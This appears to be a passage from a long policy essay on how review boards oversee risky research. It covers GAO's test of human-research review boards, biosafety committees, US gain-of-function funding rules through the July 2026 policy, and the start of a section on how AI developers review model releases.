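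None of the three boards questioned the fake researcher's CV or medical licence. The two better boards read the proposal closely and recognised that it was weak, but they did not discover that the applicant was a fraud. Someone with the skill to invent convincing animal data might have got further with them.

Three boards are too few to estimate a failure rate from GAO's one approval. Even if GAO had chosen the boards at random, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. The test does show that an approval this bad could happen at a working board that had also reviewed experimental drugs for major pharmaceutical companies. The other two boards, which were in the same business and paid in much the same way, did much better.

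Kutz's team also set up a fake IRB, with invented officials and a mailbox for an address, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it plans to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) registered the fake board. It then approved the fake company's assurance, which promised to follow federal rules and named the board as the company's reviewer. Three employees handled about 600 such filings a month, roughly ten each per working day. They checked whether applicants had supplied the necessary information but did not check whether it was true.

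HHS officials told GAO that the assurance was not a meaningful protection and that a later application for federal money would probably expose a false one. But one of the boards that rejected the device said that the assurance number on the company's website had made the company more credible. Its reviewers had assumed that someone had already checked the company.

### Few inspections and no measure of success

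GAO returned to the subject 14 years later in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), which counts about 2,300 IRBs in the United States. The HHS Office for Human Research Protections aimed to do three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, it would need more than 500 years to inspect every board once. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021.

Independent institutional review boards (IRBs), most of them commercial, reviewed 25 per cent of research on certain investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 per cent in 2021. The FDA later found that they made up less than 5 per cent of the boards it had selected for inspection, though they reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Inspecting every American IRB that often would take more than 300 inspections a year, three times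 as many as the FDA conducts with its present resources.

More visits would help find boards that break the rules, but inspectors check compliance with regulations, so they might learn little about how well reviewers judge risks. Neither agency had assessed how effectively the boards protect people, and GAO noted that no validated measures of this existed. It recommended that the agencies bring experts together to examine possible measures, such as using mock protocols and having members of other boards audit meetings, and adopt them where appropriate.

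The agencies consulted an advisory committee and held public meetings, including one in October 2024 on four ways of measuring effectiveness. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented, although HHS had not adopted any new approach. In December 2025, the protections office said that staff cuts were slowing its work on GAO's other recommendations. The government keeps a register of these boards, which Congress first required half a century ago, but still has no accepted way to tell which ones work.

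### Asking biosafety committees for their minutes

Early surveys of IBCs, like those of IRBs, mostly asked about membership. GAO sent questionnaires to the chairs of all the committees in May 1987 for *Role of Biosafety Committees* and found that members came from a wider range of scientific disciplines than in the early years. A more recent national survey, *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, compared the committees' structure, resources and practices with those of boards for human and animal research.

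In 2004, Edward Hammond tried to find out what the committees were doing. He ran the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons. According to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), he faxed 390 IBCs to ask for their minutes. The NIH guidelines already required institutions to make these available on request, so he was also testing whether the committees followed that rule.

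Most committees did badly by Hammond's standards. The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*, which gives the number of committees as 439, reports that he rated fewer than 5 per cent "adequate" on public oversight. He also filed complaints with NIH. He argued that giving such committees responsibility for dual-use research, as the Fink report had just proposed, would be unsound and potentially dangerous.

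The committees and NIH offered a milder explanation in *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), an article reprinted by GMWatch. They said that the guidelines were broad and open to several interpretations, and that many universities had misunderstood them. NIH had sent the committees two memos to clarify what it expected. In one, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (2004), Patterson, the director of the responsible NIH office, wrote that she had received a number of queries about preparing minutes and giving the public access to them.

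Committees may plausibly have misunderstood their duty to hand over minutes, but that would support part of Hammond's case. Following that rule is much simpler than deciding whether a virus experiment could help a terrorist. If committees had misread it for years without anyone correcting them, NIH could not have been supervising them closely.

Hammond's survey is weaker evidence about the reviews themselves. He opposed much biodefence research, and his ratings measured how committees answered a stranger's letter. A committee might examine experiments carefully but keep poor notes, or have a lawyer who dislikes releasing documents. For a second survey, the Sunshine Project (2006) gave committees about six weeks to reply and warned that it would file an NIH complaint against any that did not. That probably improved the response rate, but it also encouraged committees to answer defensively.

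Later investigators kept finding faults. *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, a talk announcement from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes "serious ongoing problems" in several years of survey data from hundreds of institutions. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained committee minutes through freedom-of-information requests and publishes them. Institutions now have to post their minutes, so a researcher could repeat Hammond's study without requesting them by fax and spend the time saved reading what the committees discussed.

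### What the people who apply the rules expected

The most detailed recent evidence on dual-use review comes from the workshop on the 2024 policy that Gillum and colleagues held in Reno, Nevada. They invited people from different kinds of institution through professional networks and promised them anonymity. Over two days, participants held 16 small-group discussions and two large ones. The researchers recorded the discussions and sorted more than 200,000 words of transcript by theme.

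Several participants said they could not tell which experiments the policy covered. One noted that researchers at the university altered the host range of BSL-2 organisms "all the time". The policy, read literally, seemed to cover such work. Another did not know what a risk mitigation plan should contain, and asked whether it meant using a different organism, restricting publication or not doing the research at all. Others wanted to know who would carry out inspections and what the inspectors would look for.

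Participants often concluded that the policy could not mean what it said and tried to work out what its drafters had intended. They asked for case studies showing which experiments had worried the government and why. One participant had asked the White House about promised guidance on a related policy for synthetic DNA. By this person's account, officials answered that there would be none and asked to hear what the institutions ended up doing.

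This is good evidence that experienced staff found the rules hard to apply, but it does not show how they apply them, because the policy never took effect. People who would have to do extra work also have reasons to stress its difficulties. Still, if reviewers do not know what a risk mitigation plan is for, the easiest way for them to comply is to check that the file contains one.

Researchers have studied IREs even less. Many American institutions have had these committees for about a decade, but nobody seems to have published recordings of their meetings or sent several of them the same proposal. German institutions at least report how many cases their advisory committees discuss and how many they vote against. The United States has no comparable public count, so it is impossible to say how often an IRE has made a researcher change or abandon an experiment.

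### Boston University and the limits of local approval

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a paper about an altered version of the coronavirus that causes Covid-19. The university said its IBC and the city's public health commission had approved the experiment. But officials at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH whose grants the paper acknowledged, said they had not known about it and would have wanted to discuss it beforehand. The university replied that it had no duty to tell them, because it had paid for the experiment itself and the grants had only helped develop tools the researchers used.

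This dispute was more about jurisdiction than the quality of the local review. The IBC may have judged correctly that the laboratory could do the experiment safely. The 2017 federal guidance on enhanced pathogens covered only projects that an agency was considering funding. Since the university had not asked NIH to fund this experiment, NIH had no proposal to review.

The city's approval made the review partly external, because the health commission did not work for the university and could refuse a permit. But the commission was responsible for Boston's safety, and people elsewhere also had an interest in whether the experiment should go ahead. Neither reviewer had the job of deciding that question with everyone's interests in mind, though two approvals can look like two independent opinions on it.

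### What the committees do out of sight

Defenders of the committees can fairly object that studies of meetings and minutes miss much of the work. A biosafety officer may informally advise a young researcher to use a weakened strain before the researcher submits the form. The committee then approves the form as written, and the minutes show no change. Such effects are plausible, since many researchers who went through Stanford's ethics review said it had influenced their designs. But the minutes can't confirm them, because they would look the same if nobody had given any advice.

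Committees may also discourage bad proposals. GAO's investigators dropped their applications to the two careful boards once they saw the questions they would have to answer. An honest scientist with a weak safety plan might do the same, or never apply. But this deterrence depends on a committee's reputation for asking hard questions, since an applicant who has heard that a committee approves everything has little reason to prepare.

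The best-supported defence of institutional committees is their local knowledge. Kutz's team dealt with the boards entirely by email and fax, and he acknowledged that a telephone call, a meeting or a visit would have exposed them. A university committee would have known at once that the researcher did not exist. Its members may also know which laboratory is short of trained staff or which researchers tend to leave the freezer unlocked.

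The same familiarity can make it harder to act. Gillum and colleagues cite research by Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey showing that principal investigators with high status in their institutions often resist safety requirements. A biosafety officer may know what is wrong in a famous virologist's laboratory but hesitate to delay a grant worth several million dollars.

### A study that could tell the difference

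Researchers could use the mock protocols that GAO suggested to measure separately how much attention committees pay to risk and to paperwork. They would write each test proposal in four versions, combining a minor or serious risk with complete or incomplete paperwork. A panel of specialists would agree in advance on which versions needed changes to the experiment. Committees would consent to receive a few test proposals during the year without knowing which ones they were, and each committee would see only one version of a given proposal.

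Here are invented results for the share of committees that delayed approval or demanded changes:

| | Complete paperwork | Incomplete paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Minor risk | 10% | 60% |
| Serious risk | 20% | 70% |

Suppose missing documents raise the share of proposals that committees hold up by 50 percentage points, whatever the risk, while a serious risk raises it by only 10 points, whatever the state of the documents. These committees would mostly be checking paperwork, even though they would hold up 70 per cent of the proposals that were both dangerous and incomplete. With 100 committees reviewing each version of a proposal, both estimates would have a margin of error of about 8 points, small enough to distinguish the two effects.

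The researchers would also have to record what the committees asked for, because a committee can notice a serious risk and respond only by requesting another training certificate, which does not make the experiment safer. For dual-use reviews, the test files would need to resemble worrying projects without describing a usable method, so specialists would have to write them and restrict who saw them. IRE members might resent spending time on invented experiments, though a few files a year would be a small part of most committees' work.

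Test files would still not show the effect of informal conversations. To measure it, researchers could collect a project's earliest written plan, the version submitted, the version approved and a description of the laboratory's work a year later. Specialists who did not know which version came first could then judge whether the changes had reduced the risk. Interviews could help to establish who had suggested each change and whether it would have happened without the reviewers.

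NIH's draft biosafety policy would extend institutional biosafety committee (IBC) approval to work with unmodified agents. Some universities already review this work and others do not, which may allow a useful comparison. Researchers could record how laboratories at both kinds of university plan and run the work now, and again a year after the rule takes effect. If plans became safer only where review was new, the committees probably caused some of the improvement. Researchers have at least six months to collect the first set of plans.

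## Government review of high-risk biology

Boston University's biosafety committee and its city health commission both approved the 2022 coronavirus experiment, but neither had to consider people outside Boston. National governments have that responsibility, and they have tried advisory boards, export licences, funding pauses, panels inside a government department and compulsory licences for laboratories. Reviewers in these schemes see different information at different stages, and only some can stop a project or must publish their decisions. In July 2026, the United States replaced several of its arrangements with a ban on funding the most dangerous experiments and a new federal body to review the borderline ones.

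### Two bird flu papers and an advisory board

By the autumn of 2011, Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had each made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Fouchier's group had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's group had gone to *Nature*. NIH had partly funded both projects. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. According to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the board has up to 25 voting members, from microbiologists to law enforcement specialists, and takes up questions at the government's request. Nobody had asked the board about these experiments in advance, so the altered viruses already existed when its members first read the papers.

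In December, the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the work. The research was unclassified, so the government could only pass this request on to the authors and editors. Ten days after the advice became public, three NIH leaders defended the research in the *Washington Post* under the headline "A flu risk worth taking". One was Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded it. In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson objects that nobody had carried out a risk-benefit analysis, and claims that virologists did not dare to disagree once the heads of their main funder had spoken. The claim about virologists is hard to verify, but officials who had funded the research were publicly defending it while the government was still deciding what to do with the results.

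The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised papers. It voted 18 to 0 to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. NIH accepted the advice in April, and both papers had been published by the end of June.

The board had some good reasons to change its mind. The new draft of Fouchier's paper made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died of the virus. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to send the missing details only to scientists who needed them, though that had no bearing on how dangerous the details were. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained in a letter to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting in a way that favoured publication. The board did report its votes, so the public could see the split.

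In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to the experiments, which they later extended. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the halt lasted until January 2013, a month before the US government released new rules for work with H5N1 and other dangerous agents. The government had no formal moratorium of its own during the year when the debate was most intense.

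### The Netherlands treats a manuscript as an export

The Dutch government had more legal power over Fouchier's paper than the American board did. European Union law controls exports of goods and technology with military uses, including technical information about certain pathogens. Dutch officials told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised manuscript to *Science* in the United States. He objected but applied, and the government granted the licence in April 2012.

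Erasmus MC went to court, arguing that the law exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain. A district court ruled for the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether a virologist needs a licence to publish.

The export licence requirement gave the government a real veto, since sending the paper without a licence could have been a crime. But officials were reviewing a text months after the experiment, and Fouchier had needed no such licence to make the virus. They also had little time to weigh a public health question that had just divided a board of specialists. Their decision shows that a government can find legal power over a publication when it looks for it, but the decision did not affect the risk of a laboratory accident.

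### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). That October, the government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, and asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. By NIH's count, the pause covered 21 projects, and the agency later let 10 of them continue.

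The pause reversed the usual burden of proof, because a project on the list could not resume until somebody made a case for it. It also gave the government time to study the risks and benefits, which Wain-Hobson says it had neglected to do in 2011. NIH commissioned a long independent study, and the NSABB used it in 2016 to recommend a permanent system of review before funding.

NIH still decided which projects the pause covered. In 2016, its staff considered a proposal by EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how an informal committee of NIH scientists discussed whether the work needed stricter scrutiny, then relied on assumptions and let it proceed. The article is a campaign group's reading of emails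 it selected. It is less disputed that NIH allowed the work on condition that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

Like the NIH biosafety committee's condition about gain-of-function work in May 2026, this one depended on the researchers to report information that could hurt their own interests. In 2021, NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported an experiment in which mice infected with an altered virus became sicker. EcoHealth disputed this, and NIH had no inspector in Wuhan who could have settled the matter.

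### Three projects in five years

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a framework for reviewing research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens before funding it. If an NIH institute wanted to fund a proposal that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen, it sent the proposal to a group of officials from across the department. The group weighed the risks and benefits and could recommend funding, refusal or extra conditions, but the funding agency made the decision.

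Since February 2013, HHS had required a similar review of proposals for research expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, and the new framework extended review to other pathogens. By early 2023, the group had considered only three projects. It had cleared work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier, but HHS did not announce the approvals, and the public learned of them in 2019 from a reporter at *Science*.

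Three projects is surprisingly few after a pause that covered 21. The new definition was narrower, because it required the original pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent and mostly exempted work on vaccines and surveillance. Some scientists had probably also moved to safer questions. But the group saw only the projects that the institutes sent it, so its record cannot show how many others they should have sent.

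The Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticised this first step in 2023, finding that HHS had no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so different officials could sort similar proposals differently. *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that GAO also asked HHS to tell the public who took part in the reviews, what expertise they had and how they applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and by December 2025 it had implemented none of this.

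The 2026 report also examined how HHS agencies review pathogen research in general. Their procedures mostly include assessing the pathogen, the experiment and the proposed safeguards, and the agencies can refuse to fund work whose risks the researchers cannot reduce. GAO relied on documents and interviews with officials, so its finding covers whether the agencies have sensible procedures but not how good their judgements are. GAO also found that HHS tells other federal bodies, but not the public, how many higher-risk projects it supports and what safeguards they use. It recommended that HHS publish key information about its risk reviews, and again the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

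People who ran the American system had a higher opinion of it. Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, told a Senate committee that it was imperfect but "arguably represents the most rigorous system of oversight of pathogen research in the world". She said that many other governments had drawn on it and that each policy had taken years of consultation. The system may be the most rigorous, since few countries have any special review of such experiments. But comparing it with countries that do less cannot show whether its reviewers made good decisions, and HHS published too little for outsiders to tell.

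The 2024 policy, which never took effect, would have widened the review without making it much more transparent. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus for clarity but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky projects.

### Licences and inspections

Unlike the American rules described so far, the Federal Select Agent Program applies regardless of who funds the research. Run jointly by HHS and the Department of Agriculture, it controls who may hold several dozen agents and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health, including Ebola virus and the SARS coronavirus. University, company and government laboratories must all register before they can have any of them. The FBI checks the people who will have access. Laboratories are inspected and must report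 any theft, loss or release.

For most experiments, the programme checks whether the laboratory is secure and competent, and leaves others to judge the purpose of the work. A few experiments need specific approval. For example, a registered laboratory must get the programme's agreement before deliberately making a listed bacterium resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. The federal government can therefore veto these experiments, even when they are privately funded.

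In 2007, CDC used the programme's power to suspend all work with listed agents at Texas A&M University for about a year. A researcher there had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006 after cleaning a chamber used for infecting animals, and the university had not reported it. The university later paid a $1 million fine. Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, the campaigner who had sent faxes to biosafety committees in 2004, had requested the university's records and uncovered the infection, which government inspectors had not discovered.

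Inspectors also missed a technical failure at Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah. For more than a decade, its staff sent out anthrax that they believed they had killed with radiation. Some of it was alive, and by the time a private company noticed in 2015, samples had gone to nearly 200 laboratories. Dugway had been registered and inspected throughout. Inspectors who visit every year or two can find an unlocked freezer or an outdated plan, but they are unlikely to discover that a standard procedure doesn't work.

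Canada extends licensing much further. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009, whose licensing rules took full effect in December 2015, anyone who works with a pathogen in Risk Group 2 or above generally needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada. This requirement covers salmonella as well as Ebola, and it applies to companies without public funding as well as to universities. The agency can inspect the premises and suspend or revoke the licence, and serious violations are crimes.

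An organisation applying for a research licence must also submit a plan explaining how it will identify and manage risks, including dual-use risks. This requirement resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, because the state examines the organisation's review system and leaves the review of most individual projects to the people who run that system. The law therefore closes the gap in oversight of privately funded research, but a Canadian laboratory can still overlook a dangerous experiment, much as an American one can.

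### Executive Order 14292 and a missed deadline

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order suspended federal funding for research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work and gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime.

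NIH announced in June 2025 that it would terminate or suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research under the order. The notice, which the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) passed on to researchers, defined such research broadly, as work on an infectious agent or toxin that enhances its ability to cause disease or spread. The 120-day deadline for a new policy passed on 2 September without one. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the policy for NIH before the agency let him go, told Reason (2025) that its absence was "very disappointing". Critics of the research also feared that NIH was still funding risky virology.

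The White House approved the replacement policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and released it on 28 July, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), an update from a federation of research societies.

### What the July 2026 policy does

U.S. government policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It also prohibits funding for life-science research in countries of concern, and for research abroad by institutions or people of concern. The Director of National Intelligence and three cabinet secretaries are to draw up the list of these countries, institutions and people. Other research abroad can receive federal funding only after an assessment of the possible threat and of the foreign institution's ability to supervise the work.

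Research that only might produce a dangerous result goes to the independent third-party review body (ITPRB). The funding agency sends the ITPRB the university's risk-benefit assessment and mitigation plan. The ITPRB should make a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", and the agency then decides whether to fund the project.

The members will be officials and specialists in 13 listed fields, including microbiology, clinical medicine, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. Intelligence and defence agencies must have a chance to share what they know. This addresses Salloch's complaint that scientists' ethics committees judge security risks without access to secret information.

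Agency heads can ask for an expedited review, which should take no more than 30 days. They must first consult the White House science director and the national security adviser. The project must either respond directly to a declared health or agricultural emergency or be critical to national security, and its potential benefits must exceed its potential risks. Officials could need this in a fast-moving epidemic. But an agency head who makes the request has already concluded that the benefits exceed the risks, and reviewers then have a third of the usual time to check that conclusion.

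The ITPRB could be busy from the start. If all 40 or so projects suspended since 2025 came to it at once, it would have to review about three a week to meet the 90-day target, whereas the HHS group took about five years to review three.

### Waiting for the reviewers

The policy sets its deadlines in days from 20 July 2026:

| Days | Date | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18 October 2026 | Agencies establish the ITPRB, which then writes its own charter and criteria |
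| 120 | 17 November 2026 | Funding agencies give institutions guidance; the list of foreign entities of concern appears |
| 180 | 16 January 2027 | Departments issue guidance specific to their missions; institutions set up review committees; new terms enter grants and contracts |

In early October 2026, none of these dates had passed, and the government did not appear to have announced the body's members or published the guidance. In early September, NIH still listed the flagged research as paused on its biosafety page.

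The policy describes the guidance due after 120 days and after 180 days in almost the same words. One reading is that universities get their instructions in November and departments finish their internal rules in January. NIH's notice to grant holders mentions only the 120-day deadline. The difference matters because the suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review mechanisms exist. If a project entered review on 17 November 2026 and the review took the full 90 days, the ITPRB would finish in mid-February 2027, or in mid-April if the project had to wait until 16 January. A project that NIH suspended in June 2025 would by then have been on hold for 20 to 22 months, before anyone had found it dangerous.

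### Is the review body independent?

The ITPRB is independent of the universities whose proposals it reviews. Universities cannot appoint, pay or overrule its members, who must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. In the U.S. government's summary of the policy, HHS officials promise that a "public-facing" body will evaluate risky research rigorously and impartially.

The review body is much less independent of the agencies that fund the research. Those agencies set it up, and their officials may sit on it. The policy does not fix the number of members or the length of their terms, reserve seats for people outside government, or protect members from removal. It also does not specify whether working for an agency counts as a conflict of interest when that agency wants to fund the project.

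NIH sometimes has its own stake in the research under review. The policy covers scientists in federal laboratories as well as grant recipients, so if Heinz Feldmann's group at NIH proposed a borderline experiment with Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever virus, NIH would be the applicant's employer, the funder and one of the agencies that created the reviewer. The 2011 *Washington Post* article shows that NIH's leaders can become attached to a project they have funded.

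The policy is also unclear about what happens when an agency and the ITPRB disagree. Its summary table permits funding only after the ITPRB has reviewed the project and made a recommendation to ensure that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research, which suggests that a negative recommendation would block funding. But elsewhere the recommendation only informs the agency's decision, and agencies do not have to explain why they departed from it.

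The ITPRB must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information, which goes further than the HHS group's record. The agencies report separately to three White House offices and don't have to publish those reports. A citizen might therefore read that the ITPRB had advised against a virus experiment without learning whether the agency funded it. The government could easily fix this by requiring agencies to publish each case in which they did not follow the advice and explain why.

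### Penalties, and who can ignore them

A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government may also treat a violation by one scientist as a violation by the university. HHS had already imposed a five-year ban in January 2025, when it barred EcoHealth Alliance and its former president from federal funding.

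Another provision, which may matter just as much, requires new grants and contracts to make compliance "material" to the government's payment decisions, as the False Claims Act uses that term. Under that law, someone who knowingly obtains federal money by a false claim can owe three times the government's losses. An employee who knows about the fraud can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. A technician who sees that a signed attestation is false therefore has a financial reason to report it. Technicians are in the laboratory every day, while the ITPRB's auditors will mostly work from files.

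This oversight is still mandatory only for institutions that receive federal money. An institution that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, although failing to do so might count against it if it later applied for funding. The government acknowledges in a footnote that it needs new legislation to stop all such research in the United States. A group of federal agencies is to consider rules for private projects.

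Universities that receive federal life-science money must check all their research, including projects they pay for themselves. Once a year, they must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work that is not federally funded. Boston University would have had to report its coronavirus experiment if it met either definition, but possibly only after the experiment was over. The policy bans federal funding for the most dangerous work. It does not forbid universities to do such work with a donor's money, though it encourages them to adopt procedures to stop it.

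### The dispute over the ban

Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, defended the policy in the *Wall Street Journal* in July. According to Nextgov, he wrote that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders must answer for how they evaluate and report high-risk work. HHS officials say the policy replaces several complex and subjective rules with one clear standard.

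The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) fears that the ban will damage the country's ability to deal with infectious diseases. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness. He welcomed the attempt to hold foreign laboratories to American standards. Other infectious-disease and biosafety experts warned in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

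Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, thinks such critics confuse studying natural viruses with making viruses more dangerous. His example in *Headwinds and harm* is an outbreak of Andes hantavirus on a cruise ship. Scientists could reassure the public because they had studied the natural virus and knew that it does not spread easily between people. He considers such research a duty, but asks for a single case in which making a virus more dangerous helped to produce a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine.

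GAO's 2026 report gives his challenge some support. It found that this type of research has taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread. It also found wide agreement about the risks, but no broad agreement on how far the research has led directly to vaccines or treatments. The evidence is thin on both sides, however. GAO searched publications from 2019 to 2024 and found only 11 with relevant information, seven of them commentaries. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* notes that even the NSABB has described the benefits mostly as future possibilities.

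Wain-Hobson's argument works well against making H5N1 more transmissible, but it does little to answer the complaint that the policy's definition is too broad, since about half of the suspended projects concerned tuberculosis. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts had already objected in 2025 that the executive order's vague wording could stop studies with high potential benefits and little risk, while Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. The new policy does include a footnote directing reviewers to weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and other medical countermeasures against the possible harm. How much research the ban stops will depend on how the ITPRB and the agencies use that footnote, and the ITPRB had not yet written its criteria.

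ASM's preferred remedy, better facilities and training, would reduce accidents but not the risk that somebody copies a published method. The ban addresses both risks by preventing the experiment, at least when it is government-funded. If the experiment would have produced nothing useful, the country loses very little. But reviewers have to estimate an experiment's benefits in advance, and specialists were still arguing about the benefits of the H5N1 work years after publication.

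### A board that could refuse

Some members of Congress want a reviewer outside the funding agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists three bills that would either ban federal funding for gain-of-function research or require independent federal review. One, from February 2025, would deny federal grants to institutions that do certain experiments. The other two, introduced in the Senate and House in March 2025, would create a board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk life-science research.

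An earlier version of that proposal, U.S. Senator Rand Paul's *Risky Research Review Act*, would have created a Life Sciences Research Security Board. The president would have appointed its members, most of them from outside government. Agencies would have needed the board's approval to fund a covered project.

The board could also extend its own jurisdiction. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives lists types of research, such as altering a pathogen so that it evades existing immunity or recreating an extinct one, and lets the board add others by majority vote. This would allow the board to respond to a new technique without waiting for the White House, which has promised to review its policy at least every four years. But because researchers would have no vote, the board could also keep adding categories until ordinary microbiology needed its permission.

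A statutory board would still be subject to politics, because a president can choose members who share his views. Its specialists would also come from a small field in which many people depend on NIH grants. But an agency would have to persuade Congress to change the law before it could proceed against the board's advice, whereas it may be able to go against the ITPRB by its own decision.

GAO has asked for a single federal entity with a broader scope, which would assess the combined risk from all the country's high-containment laboratories, including private research on pathogens with pandemic potential. By December 2025, the government had not created one. The March 2025 bills would not meet GAO's request either, because they concern federal funding. A private laboratory could ignore the new board, as it can now ignore the ITPRB, though it would still have to register with the Select Agent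 Program before possessing Ebola virus.

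## How review boards inside AI developers work

AI developers do not depend on federal grants, so they have set up their own review bodies and chosen how much power to give them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a procedure for using a new model's test results to decide on its release. At all three, executives or other senior staff make that decision. Outsiders may supervise the decision, advise on it or read about it later.

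### Four kinds of board

News reports use "AI ethics board" and "safety board" for groups with very different jobs. A release review group examines the evidence on a particular model and decides, or advises on, whether the company should release it. A publication review group decides whether employees may submit a research paper under the company's name. An advisory ethics board, usually made up of outside experts, advises on products or policy. A governing board consists of the company's directors, who have legal authority over the company and can replace its chief executive.

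Confusing these groups can make a company look better supervised than it is. The well-known professors on an advisory board may never see a model's test results, while the group that studies those results for weeks may consist entirely of employees.

### From test results to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, explains how the company intends to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

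According to OpenAI, its staff run automated tests that approximate dangerous abilities before releasing a model. Because a high score does not prove that a model has reached a threshold, they also consider other evidence, such as specialists' attempts to draw out harmful behaviour. They write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both reports, judges how much risk remains and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

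The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the members of the company's review board as company leaders from different departments. OpenAI's leadership appoints them and can approve or reject their recommendations. The framework did not name them, as the article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* noted at the time, so outsiders could not check whether, for example, the head of a product team was helping to judge that product's safety.

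When OpenAI accepts the remaining risk, it has to document why the risk is acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. A later reviewer can then compare those conditions with what happened. At launch, the company publishes details of its assessment in a system card, a document on the model's tests and safeguards. Under the 2026 framework, OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for advice but is not required to.

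Directors supervise these decisions through the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, originally sat on the committee but had left by September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary have a similar duty to oversee risk under the European rules.

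The Safety Advisory Group and the committee both rely on evidence that other people produce. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of press reports, says that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. This doesn't necessarily weaken the tests, since the same people could run them elsewhere in the company. But the May framework still lists the head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, so the published description of who does what may already be out of date.

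### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change, but allowed it in return for concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the agreements, counts 20 concessions. It considers the most important to be the requirement that the new corporation's directors consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions.

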